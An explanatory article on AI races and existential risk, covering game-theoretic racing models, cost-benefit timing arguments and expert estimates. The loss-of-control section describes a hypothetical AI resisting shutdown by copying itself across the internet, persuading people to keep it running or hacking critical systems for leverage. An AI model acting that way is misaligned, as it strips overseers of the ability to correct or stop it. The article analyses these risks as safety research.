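# Existential risk as a reason to mitigate AI races

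## AI races, existential risk and the argument that links them

An AI race is a competition in which each developer or state speeds up its work on artificial intelligence because it expects to lose something important if a rival wins. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many AI researchers, and the heads of several leading AI companies, think that very advanced AI could pose such a risk. Competitors in a hurry may take less care, and if these researchers and executives are right, the whole world would suffer from their mistakes.

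### Companies and states

The finishing line in an AI race is usually one of two milestones: artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches competent humans in practically every kind of mental work, or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. Having a finishing line matters to the definition of a race, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) illustrate this in *Against racing to AGI* by remarking that nobody is in a GDP race. They count an actor as racing when its decisions about AI development come mainly from the wish to speed up and reach AGI before others. Such an actor resists rules that would slow its own work and tries to slow its rivals.

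Companies race for market leadership, and one that comes second may lose its market. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models the leading laboratories as contestants for a commercial prize, each deciding how much of its computing power to put into building stronger AI models. States race for security and power, and their governments fear that coming second would mean having to obey the winner. People who want their country to race usually believe that AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate everyone else.

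The race between companies and the race between countries reinforce each other. For example, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has argued that restrictions on its use of copyrighted material would hurt the United States in its race with China. A government can restrain the race between companies on its territory by holding them all to the same rule, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that no comparable authority stands above governments.

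Talk of an AI race matters even when there is no race, because a government that believes its rival is racing has a reason to start. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, assesses the risks of both the talk and the race itself. People disagree about whether the United States and China are now racing in the strict sense.

### How AI could cause an existential catastrophe

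The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave existential risk its standard definition in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted dangers by how many people they threaten and how badly, and reserved the term for those that are both global and terminal, meaning that they would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition excludes a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, because humanity could eventually recover. It also excludes much of what other writers call catastrophic. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use that word for disasters that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but still allow recovery.

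A risk in this sense depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some of those involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Although physicists now know that it could not have, Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, because decisions have to rest on the best estimate available at the time. Someone can therefore believe that AI carries existential risk and still think that disaster will probably not happen. Estimates of its probability vary widely.

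The most discussed way AI could cause an existential catastrophe is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals that people did not intend and people can no longer stop or correct them. In an example from Bostrom (2002), someone asks a superintelligent system to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. This happens without malice, because the designers gave the system a goal but failed to build in everything else they cared about.

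Rendall and colleagues explain why people might fail to switch such a system off. It cannot finish its task once it has been switched off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to prevent this. If it were much cleverer than its operators, it could spread copies of itself across the internet, talk people into leaving it running, or break into critical systems to gain bargaining power. They grant that nobody knows whether a superintelligence would have goals that clash with human ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence, names three conditions for losing control in this way: the system must have the capabilities, it must tend to use them against its overseers, and people must have deployed it where it has the access to do harm. People decide where to deploy a system, and haste can directly affect that decision.

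Definitions of loss of control vary in scope. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also includes cases in which people passively cede control, with no AI system working against them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes cases in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" as well as cases in which it would be impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency response plan on that distinction, and adds that even an irreversible loss of control need not mean extinction. Humanity might survive with no say over its future, which would still be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

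The second route is misuse, in which the AI may do exactly what its user wants. Grey and Segerie worry that AI removes the need for a large expert team, so that one determined person could, for example, design a new pathogen. Many such attacks would be catastrophic but not existential. The third route is a seizure of power, in which a government or small group uses advanced AI to set up a regime that nobody can ever remove. Most people might survive, but humanity would still have lost its prospects. This route complicates the case against racing, because a common reason for wanting to win is the fear that an authoritarian rival would set up such a regime.

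A race could also do damage before anyone finishes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a state which expects its adversary to gain a decisive advantage has a motive to attack first. Technical work to make AI systems do what their designers intend would not remove that motive or stop a malicious user.

### The argument

The case for mitigating AI races has five premises:

1. Advanced AI carries existential risk.
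2. Care in developing and deploying it reduces that risk.
3. Competition reduces care.
4. The harm would fall on everyone, so no competitor bears its full cost.
5. Nobody could undo the harm.

Therefore, people with influence over the race should mitigate the race itself, as well as trying to make each AI system safer.

Much of this argument also applies to ordinary products. A carmaker that rushes out a model to beat a competitor may skimp on crash tests. More testing would have made the car safer, and some of the people it injures will be pedestrians who never bought one. Premises 2 and 3 apply equally to cars and AI, as does the part of premise 4 about harm the competitor doesn't bear. People don't generally conclude that governments should slow down the whole car industry. Society lets carmakers compete and deals with failures through recalls, lawsuits and new regulations.

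Mistakes that cause an existential catastrophe cannot be corrected afterwards. Bostrom observes that people learned to handle dangerous animals, epidemics and car accidents by trial and error. An existential catastrophe happens only once, so there would be no later chance to improve regulation, and after extinction nobody would be left to sue. Premises 1 and 5 therefore turn a familiar complaint about corner-cutting into a reason to act on the race in advance. Premise 4 also becomes stronger, because "everyone" now means all living people and those who would have lived later.

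Premises 2 and 3 are still open to dispute. Some supporters of racing argue that researchers can only learn to make powerful systems safe by studying them, so slower development would also slow safety work and gain little. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this argument has some merit. They reply that care also includes work outside the laboratory, such as passing laws, keeping dangerous systems away from bad actors and reaching agreements between governments, and that this work takes time however capable the models become.

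According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a company that delays a release for further testing may lose market share to one that does not. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that sensible behaviour by each competitor does not guarantee the safest result for all, but it also warns against assuming that competition always lowers safety. Liability can push companies towards caution, and customers may prefer a product that works reliably.

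The conclusion also does not follow from the five premises alone. Together they show that a race adds to the danger, but not that an attempt to reduce the race would succeed, that it would avoid handing the lead to someone more reckless, or that reducing the race would be worth delaying the benefits of AI.

### The shared harm as an externality

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on someone other than the person whose decision causes it. For example, when a factory pollutes a river, the owner keeps the profit and people downstream get the dirty water, so the factory pollutes more than it would if the owner had to pay for all the damage.

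Gan applies the idea to speed. In Gan's model, a catastrophe destroys what every laboratory has at stake, but each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. Gan calls this the hazard externality. As an invented example, suppose three laboratories each have 100 units at stake, and one of them can speed up in a way that raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. Its own expected loss is 1 unit, so it has a commercial reason to speed up if doing so improves its chances of winning the prize by an amount worth 2 units. But the added danger gives the three laboratories a combined expected loss of 3 units.

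That sum leaves out everyone who doesn't own part of a laboratory. Gan's benchmark for coordination also leaves them out, because it is the pace that would serve the laboratories' joint interest. Even laboratories that cooperated perfectly could therefore go faster than the public would want.

A factory owner who pollutes a river can live upstream, but the developer of an AI system that ends humanity dies with everyone else. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) calls existential risk non-excludable, meaning that no amount of money buys an exemption. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws the same contrast with ordinary externalities, where third parties bear all the harm. Theorists disagree about whether competitors who share the danger would hold back for their own sake.

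### Equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone. It need not be good for anyone. The best-known example of a bad equilibrium comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argue against supporters of racing, use the game to represent how those supporters see the situation. Higher numbers are better, and only their order matters.

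| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in either case, and B can reason in the same way, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by holding back. A promise to hold back does not help by itself, because each side would gain by breaking it.

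Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then add the risk of catastrophe by cutting the payoff when both race from 2 to 1. The players now lose more by failing to cooperate, but racing is still the better reply to a racing opponent, since 1 is more than 0. The dilemma would disappear only if the payoff for mutual racing fell below 0, the payoff for standing aside while the rival wins. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave that possibility open, on the grounds that extinction may well be worse than domination by an adversary. They change only the payoff for mutual racing. A country that raced alone would presumably also run some risk of catastrophe and expose its more cautious rival to it, so the 4 and the 0 ought to come down as well.

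### A race that the winner can lose

Katja Grace, who has surveyed AI researchers about these dangers, argued in Time in May 2023 that the comparison with an arms race is misleading. In a classic arms race, two countries spend wastefully on weapons and neither gains on the other, but a country that stops will lose the war, and in principle one could pull ahead and win. With AI, Grace wrote, the winner may be the AI itself. Building it first would then offer no protection, and a side could lose by rushing.

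Grace prefers the image of a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by walking carefully. One person thinks that sprinting might break the ice and drown them all, but that Bob may be about to sprint and would do it less carefully.

The contrast with AI is clearer for tanks than for nuclear weapons, which could also have destroyed both sides. But nuclear arsenals do their worst damage if somebody fires them, deliberately or by accident, whereas a superintelligence might escape control while its developers are still building or testing it. Rendall and colleagues therefore treat loss of control as a new danger, and being overtaken or stumbling into war as dangers familiar from earlier arms races.

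According to Grace, whether a single competitor does better by slowing down depends on how much safety the extra time adds, how much one side's caution protects the rest, how bad it would be to come second, and how the others respond. The people making the choice also sometimes have different stakes from the public. Whether Meta beats Microsoft, for example, may matter a great deal to the companies' investors and researchers but little to most people. Unlike the players in the table, real competitors can talk, make commitments and check on each other, or ask governments to impose rules on all of them.

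### Where the argument came from

Bostrom's 2002 paper contained the main parts of the argument but did not connect them. It listed badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity might end. It discussed arms races in the context of nanotechnology, where Bostrom noted that the nuclear arms race had happened even though people had predicted it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) applied the idea of an arms race to AI, using a mathematical model of teams that can get ahead by skimping on safety.

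The premise that AI carries existential risk reached a far wider public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, signed it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, although their companies were competing to build the technology. According to the Center's press release, no leader of Meta had signed. The statement does not mention competition, and someone could endorse it while believing that the safest course was for their own company to build the technology first.

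## Weighing an existential loss against the benefits of speed

Slowing an AI race would delay the benefits of AI along with its dangers. If advanced AI could cure most diseases, some people who would otherwise have lived would die during the delay. Whether the delay is justified depends on how bad an existential catastrophe would be and how much the extra time would reduce the risk of one.

### Why extinction may be worse than the deaths it causes

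In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone. He thought the second would be many times worse, even though it would kill only about 1% more people, or 82 million at today's population of about 8.2 billion. Survivors of the first war could rebuild over some centuries, and generations of their descendants might follow for as long as the Earth stays habitable, but the second war would prevent all of those lives.

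Bostrom put numbers on this idea in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, and each lives for about a century, there will be 10 million billion future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. By this estimate, even a very long delay is worthwhile if it makes humanity slightly more likely to survive.

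Many people don't accept that failing to create a happy person is a loss to anyone. They may hold a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Some reasons for treating extinction as special still apply on that view. People care about their children's future and about projects and cultures they hope will outlast them. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord adds that the present generation owes something to the past generations who built what it inherited.

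Irreversibility also favours caution, because a government that has slowed AI too much can change its mind, whereas nobody could reverse an extinction or learn from it. But the people who die during an unnecessary delay won't come back either, which weakens the asymmetry.

In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that the case from future generations is too demanding for a democracy to use, because it implies that governments should reduce existential risk even if this requires extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They think governments don't need it, because standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

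### A year's delay, counted in lives

A simple calculation can weigh the benefits of speed against extinction risk, counting only people alive today. About 62 million people die each year. If AI ended all death on the day it arrived, an assumption that generously favors speed, a year's delay would therefore mean 62 million more deaths. Each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million deaths in expectation, or 1% of the world's 8.2 billion people. The delay therefore saves lives overall if it reduces extinction risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points (62/82).

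How demanding this threshold is depends on the starting risk. If the risk is 1%, a year of extra work would have to remove three quarters of it. If the risk is 20%, the threshold falls to about 0.6 percentage points, because one in five of the people who die during the delay would otherwise have died in the catastrophe. The extra year then has to remove only about 3% of the risk.

Assuming that AI would end all death at once overstates the harm of delay, because new treatments have to pass trials and reach patients. If AI prevented only half of all deaths, the threshold would halve. Counting years of life rather than lives can also favour delay, because most people who die in a given year are old, whereas extinction would kill children too. This matters if AI only helps people reach a normal old age. If it stopped ageing altogether, an 80-year-old and a child would both lose centuries by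 dying early, so counting lives would be about right.

Quality of life favours speed, since a delay postpones a better life for everybody who survives it. Discounting, which gives less weight to benefits the further off they are, reduces the value of the extra centuries of life and usually favours waiting.

The calculation also depends on delay lowering the risk. Delay might not do so if safety researchers can learn little until stronger systems exist, or if less careful developers use the time to catch up. During a delay, people would remain exposed to war, pandemics and other dangers that a well-behaved superintelligence might help prevent.

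### Bostrom's timing model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers many of these complications from the standpoint of people now alive. He rejects the comparison of superintelligence to Russian roulette and instead compares it to a risky operation for a heart patient. The patient may die during the operation but will certainly die of the disease eventually without it, and can wait only so long for a better surgeon.

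His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching then raises life expectancy as long as the chance of universal death is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is roughly 40 years. This threshold depends heavily on the assumption of such long lives. If superintelligence extended life by only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

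Few people propose never building superintelligence, so Bostrom's second model is more useful. It lets the decision-maker wait while safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. These are some of the best waiting times, without discounting:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
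| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

Slow progress favours launching early because waiting reduces the risk so little. Very fast progress also shortens the wait, since the risk soon becomes small. At 20% risk and 10% progress, a discount rate of 3% a year lengthens the wait from eight months to 2.6 years.

The short delays in the table depend heavily on a simplified death rate. Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which would mean about 205 million deaths in the first year of waiting. The true number is 62 million, because the world's population is fairly young. Putting today's actual death rate into the same formula lengthens the eight-month wait to about eleven years. This overcorrects, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

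Later versions of the model separate the time before AGI exists from a pause between building it and deploying it. Bostrom expects safety work to speed up sharply once researchers can study the real system, and then to slow as they use up the easier ideas. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. If safety tests are available, basing the length of the pause on their results is better still. This plan assumes that someone will be able to pause once AGI is built, but a developer with rivals close behind may be unable to. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

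Bostrom also points out that the best launch date differs from person to person. The old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable. Olle Häggström, who is 58, is not persuaded. In *Full speed ahead*, he reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for acceleration, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances, and he worries that an AI catastrophe could kill him before he reaches 65.

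On the forum LessWrong, critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected mainly to the values built into its model. Jan Kulveit argued that ordinary people want things that life-years don't capture, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom agreed that concern for one's children favours waiting, but replied that concern for one's parents favours speed. Another commenter pointed out that death isn't the worst possibility, since a few powerful people might use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Others asked why medical research without superintelligence couldn't extend lives. Bostrom accepts that progress in such research would justify a longer wait.

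He also told his critics that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. The model isolates a different part of ethics from the one he isolated in his earlier work. Whether to delay for a few months or for a very long time depends mostly on whether future people count.

### Economic growth against extinction

Bostrom's result comes from the benefit of longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk would be worth taking for greater wealth. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, about five times the long-run American rate, and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year people use it.

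The value that American regulators put on a life implies that one more year of it is worth about six times an average person's annual consumption. This multiple rises as people get richer, because they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose by dying. In Jones's model, it is optimal to keep using the AI until the multiple equals the ratio of the growth rate to the yearly risk, a ratio that is 10 here.

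How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. When the coefficient is 1, the value of life rises slowly, so society should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. When it is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, growth divided by risk is 5, which is below 6, so society should stop immediately with either coefficient.

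Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when people adopt the technology. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| Risk aversion | AI raises growth to 10% a year | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

At a risk aversion of 2, even infinite consumption would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%, because there is a limit to how much well-being consumption can provide. Longer life has a much larger effect. It is measured in the same units as the existential risk, so a better chance of surviving each year can compensate for a chance of dying at the start.

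In Jones's model, caring more about the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. Without medical gains, a lower discount rate reduces it. If AI halves the death rate, however, a lower discount rate can push the acceptable risk above 90%, because the longer lives of every later generation then count as a benefit of AI.

That surprising result depends on a choice between AI now and no AI ever. If humanity could wait and have the longer lives later at a lower risk, it would have no reason to accept such odds. Tom Houlden's extension of *The A.I. Dilemma* allows for a pause to work on safety and for growth that doesn't come from AI, both of which weaken the case for accepting high risks. Jones's model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, a limit he acknowledges. Anyone who agrees with Parfit will think extinction is worse.

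### How much is protection worth?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the development of AI as given and asks what people should pay to make it safer. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. For comparison, the United States lost nearly 4% of its GDP in responding to Covid-19, a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

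Money can't remove all the risk, so Jones also has to guess how well the spending works. His main example has a 1% chance of extinction after ten years. Half of that risk is removable in principle, and spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. If future generations are given no value, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Counting as many future people as are alive today raises the best spending level to 29.5% of GDP.

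Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, drawing the initial risk from a range of 0 to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was tiny or the spending hardly reduced it. In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones said the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson, 2026).

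Spending on safety is a different policy from slowing down, and paying for research needn't delay a cure for cancer. Still, Jones's figures show that losing several per cent of GDP isn't a decisive objection to a slowdown that would remove a substantial part of a 1% risk.

### How likely is the catastrophe?

The largest survey of experts dates from 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Jones reports that the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and that the averages were above 10%. The same researchers gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues note that many people now expect AGI within a decade, so the survey is better evidence of the field's views in 2023 than of its views today.

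Some prominent researchers have since become more worried. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, long expected AI to advance gradually and safely. In September 2026, he warned of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk of human extinction was "a not unreasonable estimate". Also in September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate above 10% within a decade, but judged current models to be low-risk.

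These are judgements by well-informed people, and there are no past cases to check them against. They also describe different things. Christiano gave no number, and loss of control is not the same as extinction. Ord's widely quoted estimate of one in six covers existential catastrophes of every kind up to 2100, with AI as the largest contributor. The case for a delay depends on how much it would lower the risk, which none of these estimates gives directly.

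### The sceptics

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks the danger is far smaller. He argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will make AI safe through gradual improvement, as they did with jet engines. The first point doesn't fully address the worry about loss of control, because a system with no desire to dominate could still resist being switched off to finish its task. The second point is stronger if early failures are small enough to learn from. Jet engines had many such failures, and AI may too, but a race leaves less time to learn from each one before a more powerful system arrives.

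Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, since neither past cases nor an accepted theory supports them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they add that AI will change the world slowly, as electricity did, because organisations take decades to adopt a new technology. People would then have time to keep control of it.

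If the probability is unknown, though, policymakers can't assume it is negligible, and they can still ask how high it would have to be to change their decision. Slow adoption offers less protection if an AI company uses the dangerous system to build that system's successors. Rendall and colleagues think this process may already have begun, given how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents, but they acknowledge doubts about whether it will lead to an explosion in capabilities.

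The philosopher David Thorstad argues that if existential risk is as high as pessimists estimate, the argument from future generations is weaker. In the simplest model in *High risk, low reward*, every century of human existence has the same value and the same chance of extinction. If that chance is 20%, humanity can expect the equivalent of only four more centuries. Halving the risk in this century would add the equivalent of half a century, and removing it entirely would add one, because the danger in later centuries would still keep the expected future short.

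The benefit becomes very large only if humanity is passing through a short dangerous period, after which the risk drops and stays low. With a 20% risk per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts for twenty centuries, the same cut is worth less than half of one. Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom or wealth would reduce the risk far enough or soon enough, but sets aside the possibility that AI itself would end the dangerous period. Supporters of the astronomical argument often rely on that possibility, which supports building superintelligence carefully more than it supports never building it.

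Thorstad's objection does less to weaken the case for a modest delay. Even in the simplest model, lowering this century's risk from 20% to 19% is worth a twentieth of a century, or five years of life for all of humanity. That benefit could easily justify giving up one year of faster progress.

### How low would the probability have to be?

If only people now alive count, the size of the risk limits how long a delay can be worthwhile. A 10% risk amounts to 820 million expected deaths, as many as occur in about 13 years. If AI would end death as soon as it arrived, a delay longer than that would lose more lives than it saved, even if it removed the whole risk. The limit is 16 months for a 1% risk and about seven weeks for a 0.1% risk. The limits are longer if AI would save fewer people.

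Jones's model of spending has a cut-off in a similar range. Under his main assumptions about how effective the spending is, the best level is 8.3% of GDP when the risk is 0.5%, and zero when the risk is 0.1%.

If all 10 million billion of Bostrom's future people count equally, a year's delay is worthwhile once it lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by about six in a billion. Almost any risk would justify delay by that standard, which is a reason to distrust it. Nobody can estimate a policy's effect to within a few billionths, and a slowdown could just as easily raise the risk by that much.

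If the existential risk from AI is around 10%, a slowdown can be justified by counting only people now alive. It would save more of them than would die because of the delay if each year of it removed about 7% of that risk, even if AI would otherwise have ended all death immediately.

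## Working out how competition lowers safety

How much safety competitors give up depends on how close they are in the race, how much they fear losing and what they know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues derived this from a simple game-theoretic model in *Racing to the Precipice*, and several later models build on it.

### The rules of the game

Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. Each also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. For example, a team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.5 scores 0.4 and would lose to a team with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.2, which scores 0.5.

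The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, and the losers' precautions make no difference. Everyone gets 0 in a disaster. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e, or enmity, is how much a team minds a rival's safe win. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that at e = 0.4, a rival's win is 40% as bad as a disaster.

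### Why the leader cuts corners

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader's capability is higher by Δ. The leader would like to choose complete safety, but the follower could then overtake it by taking fewer precautions.

If the leader's safety level is s, the follower has to go just below s − Δ to win. Its expected payoff from winning is then about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. The follower is indifferent between the two when:

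s − Δ = (1 − e)s

This simplifies to s = Δ/e. Any higher safety level would tempt the follower to overtake, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

When e = 1, the follower gains nothing from a rival's win and is willing to drop every precaution, so the leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster.

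At e = 0.4, the same lead gives a safety level of 0.5. The follower could win by lowering its safety to 0.3, but its expected payoff would then be 0.3, the same as it gets by losing (0.6 × 0.5), so it has no reason to overtake. Both teams would still do better if they could commit to complete safety. The leader would still win, and the payoffs would double, from 0.5 to 1 for the leader and from 0.3 to 0.6 for the follower.

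If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average gap between two teams is one third. At maximum enmity, the average safety level is therefore also one third, and the average risk of disaster is two thirds.

The average risk of two thirds follows from the assumption that a team which takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so it is not a forecast for AI. If such a team had only a 10% chance of causing one, the average risk would be just under 7%. The model does show that competition can eliminate most of the precautions a team would have taken on its own.

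### Rivals, enmity and the spread of capability

The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* also give the average risk in other races where every team knows the others' capabilities.

| Teams | Enmity | Range of capabilities | Average risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 42% |

Extra teams raise the risk because they narrow the gap between the best team and the runner-up. With five teams, the average gap is only one sixth. Gan cites a related 2026 finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry's fixed resources among more competitors shifts those resources towards speed.

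Lower enmity reduces the risk because the follower has less to gain by overtaking. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging rival projects. An agreement to share profits could also help. Enmity may be hard to reduce between states. Rendall and colleagues worry that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In this model, seeing it as unacceptable means a value of e close to 1.

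A wider range of capabilities makes skill more important than corner-cutting. Armstrong and colleagues think that the technology mostly determines this range. They can only suggest steering research towards approaches where skipping precautions saves little time.

In this model, a bigger lead is always safer, but this result assumes that the follower accepts defeat. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, looks at when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower holds back unless it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile, a larger gap can increase the risk. Protecting one country's lead could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how its rivals feel about losing.

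### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make the race more dangerous. The table shows the average risk for two teams at maximum enmity.

| Range of capabilities | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0 to 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

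In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought the assumption that a team does not know its own capability was close to the real situation in AI, because researchers knew their resources but not how hard the problem was or which approach would work. A team in that position already has an even chance of winning. Cutting precautions improves its chances slightly, but also makes a disaster more likely in all the cases where it would have won anyway.

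When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the big risks. A weak team wins only if its rival is also weak, which becomes rare as the range of capabilities widens. When both teams know both capabilities, the winner takes big risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, which happens more often than both teams being weak. At low enmity, however, the risk can be higher when teams know only their own capability. With enmity e = 0.5 and capabilities from 0 to 1, the risk is 56% in that case and 42% when teams know both capabilities.

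These results seem to support secrecy in bitter races, although Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. The case for secrecy also depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this assumption with a contest in which luck also matters. They call the importance of a lead "decisiveness". A team whose score is higher by 0.2 wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 88% of the time when it is 10. As decisiveness increases without limit, luck disappears and the leader's safety level is again Δ/e.

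In both models, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, and close rivals are dangerous when a small lead settles the race. The models differ on races where luck matters more. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that in these races, making everyone's capabilities public is safer than each state knowing only its own. Close rivals have little reason to cut corners if doing so barely changes their chances of winning, and openness keeps a state from wrongly believing it is behind and taking desperate risks. In their main example, where enmity is 0.9, secrecy is safer only when decisiveness is above 6, the level at which a lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time.

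Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, was public and showed the Americans that they had a close rival. They revived a delayed satellite programme and launched a satellite within four months.

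In these examples, secrecy and openness each sped up a race, but the number of missiles is weak evidence of how carefully anyone built them. The atomic bomb is a closer match. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. Once the estimates had narrowed and a bomb looked achievable, the United States spent far more to build one quickly and went ahead with the first test despite the worry that it might ignite the atmosphere.

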